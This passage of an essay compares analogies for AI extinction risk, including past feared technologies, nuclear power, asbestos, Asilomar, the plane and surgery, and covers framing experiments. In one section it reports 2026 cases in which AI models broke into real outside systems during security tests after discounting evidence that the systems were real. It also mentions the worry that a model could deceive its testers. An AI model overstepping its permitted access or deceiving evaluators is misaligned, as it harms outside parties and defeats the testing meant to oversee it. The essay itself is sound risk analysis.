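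A danger that looks local may also spread. Smallpox crossed the Atlantic with settlers, reaching the Caribbean by 1518 and Mexico by 1520, and from there it killed people who had never seen a European. The sponsors of the early voyages could reasonably have thought that they risked only some ships, their cargo and the men aboard. Anyone who defends an AI project by saying that its possible harm is as limited as the loss of a ship therefore has to explain what would keep the damage from spreading.

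## Past technologies that were feared and adopted

Skeptics argue by induction from past technologies. Critics predicted disaster from railways, electric light and genetic engineering, and the disasters did not come, so skeptics conclude that we should discount today's predictions of disaster from AI.

### The argument and its proponents

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by a16z, Marc Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He refers readers to Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions. But he concedes that many technologies have also led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about." This history therefore can't show that AI won't kill everyone. To argue that, he relies on a separate claim that AI is code people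 build and control, and that it "doesn't have goals."

Yann LeCun prefers to compare AI with the jet engine. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as comparing worry about superhuman AI with worry about turbojet safety in 1920, and as expecting safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement." According to TechSpot, he made much the same comparison to the BBC but used the year 1930, saying that nobody had invented the turbojet by then. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one in January of that year. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he imagined engineers in 1960 putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He called that stupid, and said that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers died in the process.

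LeCun accepts the plane analogy's point that nobody should board an untested plane, but he disputes that AI developers are about to fill one. The history of jets shows what his alternative involves. The first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in midair in early 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean, tested another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water until it burst, and concluded that metal fatigue was to blame. Their findings made later airliners safer. LeCun can rely on the same process for superintelligence only if developers find the fatal flaws in systems too weak to kill everyone.

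The most careful version of this analogy is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the new machinery. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and fix them.

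Narayanan and Kapoor describe companies cutting corners on safety in steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation until regulators made them stop. They don't say that past fears were groundless, and their reading of the history is better than Andreessen's because many of the dangers were real. A locomotive killed a member of Parliament, William Huskisson, on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. People made railways and electricity acceptably safe with signals, brakes, insulation and inspectors, often after somebody had died.

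### Choosing the cases before counting them

To estimate from this history how often fears about new technologies were justified, we need a rule for choosing cases that we can apply without knowing how each one ended. One possible rule is to include every technology that a recognized scientist or regulator warned about before it was in wide use. Pessimists Archive doesn't follow such a rule, because its purpose is to collect warnings that look foolish now. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has the opposite problem, since most of its cases are warnings that people wrongly ignored.

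Leaded gasoline was adopted despite early warnings. Several American workers died making the additive in 1924, and public health experts warned about the exhaust, but sales resumed in 1926 after a brief halt. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Asbestos was also used long after its dangers were reported. A British factory inspector described them in 1898, but Britain did not ban it until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands.

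CFCs and thalidomide did great harm too, but hardly anyone feared them at first. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and more than 10,000 children were born with deformities because their mothers had taken it. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug.

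| | Serious harm followed | Little or no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Credible people warned early | Leaded gasoline, asbestos | Saccharin, food irradiation |
| Hardly anyone warned | CFCs, thalidomide | Zippers, ballpoint pens |

The inductive argument is about the top row, because people have already warned about AI. Its proponents need to know what share of credible warnings came to nothing, and nobody has a complete count. The broader claim that new technologies generally turn out well also has to cover the bottom row, which includes thalidomide.

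Warnings can also be hard to judge afterward, because people may act on them and prevent the harm. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that this avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. A reader who knew only that the catastrophe never came might dismiss the ozone warning as needless panic, and at least one book in the 1990s did. Similarly, people still argue about the Y2K computer bug because programmers spent years fixing it before the date arrived.

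Even a good count wouldn't tell us how to act, because the two kinds of error can differ greatly in cost. Work from 1978 by the economist Talbot Page, which a National Academies volume describes, calls for the probability and the cost of each. Suppose that a needless precaution costs *C*, and that ignoring a true warning costs *L*. If the warning has a probability *p* of being true, heeding it is the better choice when:

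*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If ignoring a true warning does 20 times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, people should heed a warning when the probability that it is true exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. They should then heed it even if nine in ten warnings like it have been false. The threshold is low because *C*, the harm from a needless precaution, is small compared with *L*, the harm from ignoring a true warning. Bostrom would dispute that *C* is small for a long delay to superintelligence, because he counts everyone who dies waiting.

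### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count needless precautions is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

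The table counts the verdicts they list case by case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Cell phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
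| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine false alarms led to warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, extra corn planting in 1971 against a blight that did little damage, and the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976. Only the alarms over saccharin and irradiated food involved fear of a product or technology.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but their method can't support this. A lawyer who reviews 88 appeals and finds four wrongful convictions learns how often those appeals are justified, not how often courts convict innocent people. Similarly, the study measures how reliable critics' complaints of false alarms are. It gives people reason to check such complaints before repeating them, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings are false.

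The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If we count only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, four of the 32 cases, or about 13 percent, were false alarms. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and to have led to regulation, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56 percent.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) disputed the verdicts in an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the idea of counting but objected that they had labeled many uncertain risks "real," for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes. Some of their entries support his objection. They list the flavoring MSG as a real risk, though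 the Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they publish the whole list so that others can try.

Their definition also leaves out needless fears that never led to regulation. The MMR scare doesn't count, although it led British parents to refuse a vaccine that protected their children. This omission is reasonable in a study of governments but a serious gap for the argument about AI, because Andreessen complains about panics as well as laws.

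The swine flu campaign shows that a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A new strain had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the 1918 flu, and experts believed that new strains always led to major epidemics. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar pandemic, the money was well spent as long as the chance of one was above about 2 percent.

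The epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the campaign after vaccinating 40 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. It was sensible to prepare, but injecting people without waiting for more evidence is harder to defend.

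### Nuclear power

Andreessen's main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. His 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoted in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime." The principle, roughly that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, is usually traced to West German environmental law of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a main concern. This history weakens his claim about the principle's origin, but his claim about deaths is better supported.

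In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing coal and gas. Estimates of how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill range from about 4,000 to 60,000. Even at the highest estimate, it would take about 30 accidents as deadly as Chernobyl to equal the number of deaths prevented.

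We can similarly estimate the deaths caused by not building reactors. A commonly used European estimate gives about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and less than 0.1 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with it prevents roughly 200 deaths a year. If fear stopped 100 such reactors that would each have replaced coal for 30 years, it led to about 600,000 deaths. If they would have replaced gas, the figure is about 70,000. These figures are illustrative, and newer coal plants with better filters kill fewer people.

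They also assume that fear stopped the reactors. Hansen and Tickner point out that American utilities were backing out before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and canceled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. If fear explains only a quarter of the lost reactors, the same fraction applies to the deaths. Supporters of nuclear power reply that safety rules caused some of the later rise in costs, which makes fear and economics hard to separate.

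Germany provides clearer evidence, because after the Fukushima accident in 2011 it closed reactors that were already built and working. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra coal burned in their place killed about 1,100 people a year, deaths that construction costs can't explain. Yet Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, because critics of the moratorium had overlooked waste and cost, and because the American moratorium was never official. Their tally of four therefore leaves out what may be the most harmful overreaction on the list.

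The economist John Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen picked the wrong technology to be optimistic about. He notes that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity. Per gigawatt, solar panels produce only about a fifth as much electricity over a year as reactors, but that is still a lot of new power. Having an alternative can make caution much less harmful, as with the second bridge in the taxi case, but cheap solar power arrived too late for people who breathed coal smoke in the 1980s.

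Nuclear power is good evidence that excessive caution can kill people without anyone noticing, because nobody can name the victims. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the right comparison for AI accidents, since the damage from a reactor is mostly local. For the same reason, the lesson doesn't extend to a disaster that kills everyone. The benefits of cleaner air could outweigh the harm from several Chernobyls, but only because there would be survivors to benefit.

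### When scientists checked first

In a few cases, scientists asked beforehand whether an experiment could cause a global catastrophe. The best-known worry, that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, came from Edward Teller in 1942. He and his colleagues compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the air would lose more energy than fusion released at any temperature, so the reaction should die out.

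The full written report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test. It ends by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been willing to go ahead only if the risk was below about three in a million. A risk of three in a million would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, given the 2.3 billion people then alive. Hans Bethe, who had checked the calculation, denied there was any such probability and said the reaction was impossible.

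Bethe was right, but good physicists can miscalculate. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The force was 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. When an expert puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance that the expert has made a mistake may be much larger.

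Biologists faced a danger that was harder to estimate in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, but ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Riskier work required stricter precautions, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them from 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated.

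The feared epidemic did not happen, and some participants, including James Watson, came to see the episode as an overreaction. If they were right, the overreaction did little harm. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months, and by 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Physicists made a similar assessment of the risks of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same form. Reviewers replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group concluded that the risk over the collider's lifetime was at most about one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that with 6 billion people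 alive, even this could mean an average loss of 120 lives, which no laboratory would accept if the victims were its neighbors. The figure was an upper limit and the true risk was probably far lower, but Kent was right that somebody should have asked how low the limit needed to be.

All these projects went ahead without the scientists waiting for absolute proof, and to that extent they support boldness. But an accelerationist can't cite them as cases where people ignored the worriers, because the worriers were experts on the project and their colleagues took the question seriously enough to work on it. The cases support checking first, then acting if the check comes out well.

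A similar check on superintelligence would be much harder. Teller's group could use known laws of physics, and the collider reviewers could point to collisions in nature. Asilomar is the closest parallel, because the biologists had neither a reliable calculation nor a natural experiment and had to start with safer versions of their experiments. They also had less competition than AI developers and no products to sell yet, which made it easier for them all to stop.

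### A record that only survivors can keep

Suppose that people have feared and then adopted 50 important technologies, and that humanity has survived them all. If each had carried an independent 6 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all 50 would have been less than 5 percent, so we can be fairly confident that the typical risk was lower than that. If each had carried a 2 percent risk, the chance would have been 36 percent, which is too high for our survival to rule out a risk of that size. To be equally confident that the typical risk was below 1 percent, we would need to have survived about 300 technologies. Most of the 50 also provide very little evidence, because nobody could describe how a railway or an electric lamp would kill everyone.

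Even this overstates what we can learn, because of an observer selection effect. People can observe only histories in which someone survived. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth that each adopt 50 technologies, each carrying a 6 percent risk of extinction. People survive on about 45 of the planets and die out on the rest. Historians on the surviving planets all find that no technology caused extinction, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless.

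A careful historian can include the Vivaldi brothers' lost galleys in a list of voyages, because people in Genoa knew that they had not come back, but if our civilization went extinct, no historian would be left to record it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect weakens the evidence from past survival. Some argue that survivors should also treat their own existence as evidence, since they were more likely to exist if the technologies were safe. On that view, the clean record is as good evidence of safety as it would ordinarily be. The selection effect also does little to hide smaller disasters. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect to find many that had killed a tenth of humanity, and we don't. This is somewhat reassuring about technologies whose accidents vary in size, but much less so about one that would either do little harm or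 kill everyone.

Scientists can sometimes avoid relying on Earth's own survival as evidence of safety by looking elsewhere. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, physicists pointed to old white dwarfs and neutron stars that had survived cosmic rays for billions of years. If such collisions destroyed stars, people on Earth could notice that the stars were missing. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom considered a harder case, a catastrophe that would destroy everything in its path and leave nothing to see. They reasoned that if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed late, so the risk from natural events of this kind is probably below one in a billion per year. Nobody has found a comparable way to measure the risk from superintelligence.

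### Does AI belong in the class?

Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can compare it to electricity and the internet, while someone who fears it can compare it to the arrival of a more powerful group, such as the Spanish in Peru, where the record is much worse. Debaters call this reference class tennis, because each side answers the other's comparison with a new one. To get further, they have to say which features made the earlier fears needless and whether AI shares them.

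Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. They can consistently use electricity to predict how quickly businesses will adopt AI, because that is a different question. But if past cases can't show that the risk of catastrophe is high, they can't show that it is low either, so the inductive argument can't support a conclusion about extinction.

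They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through further research. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes this as advice to set such risks aside. It compares the advice with early 2020, when some people trusted base rates and thought a global pandemic unlikely, while others looked at how quickly Covid-19 was spreading. The reply concedes that many other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but argues that people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as though they were sure of being safe.

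The warning is fair, but it reads Narayanan and Kapoor harshly, since they want governments to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their own example supports more than they conclude from it, because astronomers kept measuring even though the risk was speculative. The astronomers had seven years before the possible impact. When it wrote its reply, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which could leave people less time than the astronomers had.

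The two sides also disagree about where the danger would arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, which careful institutions do slowly. They say a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would fail its early tests, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. The AI Futures Project answers that the least careful users set the pace, and that the AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately, matter most.

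Each side could find support in events from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

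These incidents are hard to reconcile with a16z's picture of AI as a machine no more likely to come alive than a toaster. AI can be risky without being alive or wanting anything as a person does, because a system given a task will find its own way to complete it, including ways its makers did not intend. Railways and electric lamps never did this, and although a faulty boiler could explode, it could not look for a way around its safety valve.

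Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the damage was limited, that people found out, and that developers could correct the setup. So far the failures have been more like the Comet's than like the end of the world. But they happened in testing, which is supposed to catch dangerous behavior before it can affect anyone outside. A jet engine test can injure people standing nearby, but a system that can break into other computers can do harm far from the test unless it is securely contained, and in these cases the testers did not know that their containment was flawed.

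## Comparing all five analogies on the same questions

A heart patient, a ship's crew, a factory owner buying new machinery, an airline passenger and a homeowner each have to decide about a risk. The table compares their decisions on the same seven questions, with the answers for superintelligence in the last column. In four of the analogies, "doing nothing" means declining the risk, for example by staying ashore or keeping the old machinery, but for the homeowner it means going without insurance.

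| | Surgery | Voyages | Past technologies | Plane | Insurance | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is doing nothing dangerous? | Yes, often fatal | Usually not | Sometimes | No | Yes, but a fire is unlikely | Yes for people alive now; **disputed** for humanity |
| How large is the gain? | Months to decades of life | Unknown, sometimes vast | Often large | The story doesn't say | Protection from ruin | **Disputed:** from no extra years to over a thousand |
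| Does waiting lower the risk? | Yes, if surgeons keep learning | Yes, if other ships keep sailing | Yes, as engineers learn from accidents | Yes, another flight may be safer | No | **Disputed:** depends on safety research |
| Can the choice be reversed? | No | Ships can turn back | Usually, but slowly | Not after takeoff | Yes, at renewal | A failed launch, no; a pause, **disputed** |
| Is fate shared? | No | Only within a ship or fleet | Rarely | Yes, by everyone aboard | No | Yes, if the result is extinction |
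| Are the odds measured? | Usually | Rarely | Mostly afterward | For ordinary flights | Yes | No, experts' estimates differ widely |
| Who decides? | The patient | Sponsors and captains | Companies, buyers and regulators | Each passenger | The homeowner | Mainly a few companies; who should is **disputed** |

None of the five analogies matches superintelligence in every row. In five of the seven rows, people dispute at least part of the answer for superintelligence. Analogies are persuasive because they replace these disputed answers with settled ones from other situations, but those answers may be wrong for AI.

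An analogy can be useful even where it doesn't match. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, replies that writers often use the comparison for purposes that don't depend on similarity. Similarly, a reader who notices that a failed operation kills only one patient has good reason to ask what would change if it killed everyone.

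### The plane

The plane analogy is right that everyone aboard shares the same fate, that nobody can get off halfway, and that the passengers depend on engineers whose doubts they would be foolish to ignore. But it leaves out where the plane is going and what will happen to people who stay at the airport.

Most readers assume, as in ordinary travel, that the trip is pleasant but unnecessary and the terminal is perfectly safe. If the airport is instead on an island where a volcano is erupting, and a third of the people who stay will die, boarding is the better choice even with a 10 percent chance of a crash. But if a safer plane will arrive before the lava reaches the airport, the passengers should wait for it.

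Harari, Harris and Raskin did consider the destination when they wrote that AI's benefits would be worth little if the foundations of society collapsed. That is true, but the prize in any gamble is worth little to someone who loses, so we also need to know how much AI's benefits would be worth if society did not collapse.

The plane analogy shows that a 10 percent risk of extinction needs a very good reason, and that people can reasonably refuse it without first proving that extinction will happen. It can't show that such a risk is always too high.

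AI developers test their models before releasing them, but passengers might not find the tests reassuring. Häggström points to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research. He argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model could deceive its testers. Aircraft engineers can't test every situation either, but they don't have to worry that an aircraft will deceive them.

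### Insurance

A fire insurer can pay for a burned house because most of its other customers' houses are still standing. Insurance makes a loss easier to bear, but it couldn't do so if everyone died at once, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or receive the money.

Measures described as insurance against an AI catastrophe are actually prevention, more like a sprinkler system than an insurance policy. A sprinkler makes the worst outcome less likely, whereas a policy reduces the loss if it happens. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972 and called prevention "self-protection." If the house burns down despite the sprinkler, the owner loses both the house and the price of the sprinkler.

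Prudent people protect themselves against unlikely disasters, but they also need to know how well the protection works. Spending 1 percent of national income on a precaution would be a bargain if it lowered the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, but a waste if it did nothing, however terrible extinction would be.

The insurance analogy works best for modest precautions, such as better security, outside audits and perhaps a delay of a few weeks. It is a poor argument for stopping AI development for decades, because people would die waiting for the benefits. A homeowner pays for their own protection, but the harm from a long delay would fall mostly on the old and the ill, while younger people would get most of the protection.

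### Surgery, voyages and past technologies

Unlike the plane story, the surgery analogy involves a patient who is already in danger and has a lot to gain. It is also the best of the five on timing, because the patient can wait for a better surgeon. But it leaves out shared fate, and it suggests that someone has measured the odds and that the patient will make the final decision.

An operation also begins at a definite moment. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that AI may instead arrive through many small advances and uses. He thinks the same tradeoffs would apply, but a gradual process could be safer than an operation, because people might have many chances to stop, or more dangerous, because they might never notice that it had begun.

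The voyage analogy is better than surgery at showing how little the people in charge may know about where they are going, but it leaves out the danger to people who stay at home.

Past technologies show that fears can be mistaken and that caution can be harmful, but they are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because people always survived to learn from the accidents.

### Three observers

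Suppose Clara, Daniel and Esther all expect superintelligence to bring large medical gains if it goes well, and expect safety research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. They differ in their estimates of the risk or in whose interests they count.

| | Clara | Daniel | Esther |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) if the launch is now | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Who counts | People alive now | People alive now | Future generations too, with great weight |
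| Is doing nothing dangerous? | Yes | Yes | Only slightly |
| Is waiting worthwhile? | No | Yes, for some years | Yes, for decades |
| Best analogy | Surgery soon | Surgery after a wait | The plane |

Clara's 1 percent risk of extinction means an average loss of 80 million lives, about as many people as now die in 16 months. Another year of safety research would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, saving about 8 million lives on average, but 62 million people would die during that year. If she expects superintelligence to save many of them, she should prefer the surgery analogy and an early operation. The analogy to past technologies suits her less well, because even she thinks there is some chance of extinction. She should also like the insurance analogy for precautions that cause no delay.

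For Daniel, the first year of research lowers the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, saving about 160 million lives on average. That is more than the 62 million people who die that year, so he should wait. He too should prefer the surgery analogy, but with a surgeon who is still improving. On this rough count, he should stop waiting after about nine years, when another year of research would save fewer people than would die during it. If he came to believe that safety research had stopped making progress for good, he would have no reason to wait, even though his P(doom) would still be 20 percent.

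Esther agrees with Daniel about the risk, but she cares most about humanity as a whole, which is not about to die of old age. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 1 in 1,000, the figure used earlier, she should wait about 29 years. The plane analogy suits her because everyone is aboard, the terminal is fairly safe and a later flight will be safer. If she thought extinction from other causes was much more likely, the terminal would no longer seem safe, and the surgery analogy would suit her better.

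Whether Clara would change her mind if she adopted Esther's values depends on the yearly risk from other causes. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, she would wait only about seven months, because her P(doom) is already so low. If it is 1 in 10,000, she would wait about 22 years.

Each of the three already had beliefs about the risk, the value of waiting and whose interests count, and preferred the analogy that fit those beliefs. None of them learned anything about AI from it. Someone who hears that Clara prefers the surgery analogy can guess what she thinks about AI, but has no new reason to agree with her.

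### Survival and mortality

Many people hear an analogy before they have formed such beliefs, and the wording may then influence their decision.

In a well-known medical experiment, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 would survive the treatment, 68 would be alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the numbers were 100, 77 and 22.

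Some participants read how many patients would survive, and others read how many would die. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75 percent of those who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 58 percent of those who read about deaths. The wording influenced the physicians too.

Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger difference, 81 percent against 20 percent. But they noticed that many students had misread the numbers. In the mortality version, students read that of 100 surgery patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure included the earlier ones, but some students added them and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

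In a second experiment, some students read a clearer version, which said that 10 would die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The difference almost disappeared, with 73 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 71 percent in the mortality version. Much of the effect in this problem may therefore come from the confusing numbers rather than the word "die." Two earlier studies that also counted the deaths in each period separately had conflicting results on whether the effect remained.

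People could make the same mistake with forecasts about AI. If a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent by 2030 and 25 percent by 2040, the second figure includes the first. A reader who adds them will think the risk is 35 percent.

McNeil and colleagues also found that people were more attracted to surgery when given life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at different dates. This matters for Bostrom's argument, which mainly uses life expectancy. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence at a 50 percent risk of extinction raises life expectancy from 40 years to 700. But the same model implies that for the first 28 years, a person would be more likely to be alive without the launch. At a 10 percent risk, this period lasts a little over four years. The period would be longer with a more realistic death rate. Both descriptions are correct, and a person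 deciding whether to accept the risk should hear both.

Alarming words can also make a risk sound more immediate than it is. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares see creating superintelligence as far worse than giving all of humanity a death sentence. He adds in a footnote that people sentenced to death in the United States live an average of about 22 years after the initial sentence, and that only 16 percent of death sentences end in execution.

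### Beasts and viruses

In the best-known experiments on metaphor, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short text about rising crime in a city that described crime as either a beast or a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely to favor tougher law enforcement, while those who read the virus version gave more support to social reform. Most people in the virus group still preferred law enforcement, but by a smaller majority, as the Institute for Law & AI review notes.

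In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), the metaphor influenced people who couldn't remember it as much as those who could. Few thought it had played an important part in their decision.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers argued in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) that the original design left room for other explanations. They ran four experiments that included a version of the text without either metaphor and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more likely to favor enforcement whichever version they read.

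Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and again found an effect. A separate German study in 2016 also reproduced the main result. The evidence suggests that a metaphor can sometimes change a policy preference, but too unreliably to assume that the plane analogy has frightened readers into supporting a pause.

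### Experiments on descriptions of AI

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 Americans watched either a short video presenting AI language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among the others. A second study nine months later, with 604 people, found the same pattern.

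People trusted the models' answers most after the tool video, with an average of 4.77. The companion video, with an average of 4.31, didn't increase trust. Yet *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who describe AI as a friend or an assistant tend to trust it more. This may be because people who already trust AI choose friendly metaphors for it, just as Clara chose the surgery analogy because of what she already believed.

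A change of style alone may have little effect on people's views. In a study of 815 people, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants articles that described AI in either human or mechanical terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think," and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to participants' views on AI. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, and afterward they were less positive about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure to human terms might still have an effect.

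The two experiments are compatible because Hou and colleagues changed the style but kept the facts the same, while the videos made different claims about what AI is. Emphasizing different facts can also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans about either the good or the bad effects of AI on the environment. The good news lowered support for regulation, and the bad news raised it.

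The plane and surgery analogies differ in content as well as style, because only the patient is already in danger. This difference could influence people more than a few human-sounding verbs do. None of these experiments tested the two analogies, but a researcher could give two groups the same facts about AI, add the plane story for one group and the surgery story for the other, and ask both what risk they would accept.

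Estimates of the risk can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about AI. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterward. People who knew less beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend, so other people might react differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts showed no clear change in their views after reading articles about AI safety.

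### Telling each story the other way

A simple precaution is to restate an analogy in the opposite terms before relying on it. Someone who gives the chance of death should also give the chance of survival, and someone who describes what people gained should also describe what they lost. The restatement should also include anything important that the usual version leaves out.

| Analogy | Usual version | Opposite version |
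|---|---|---|
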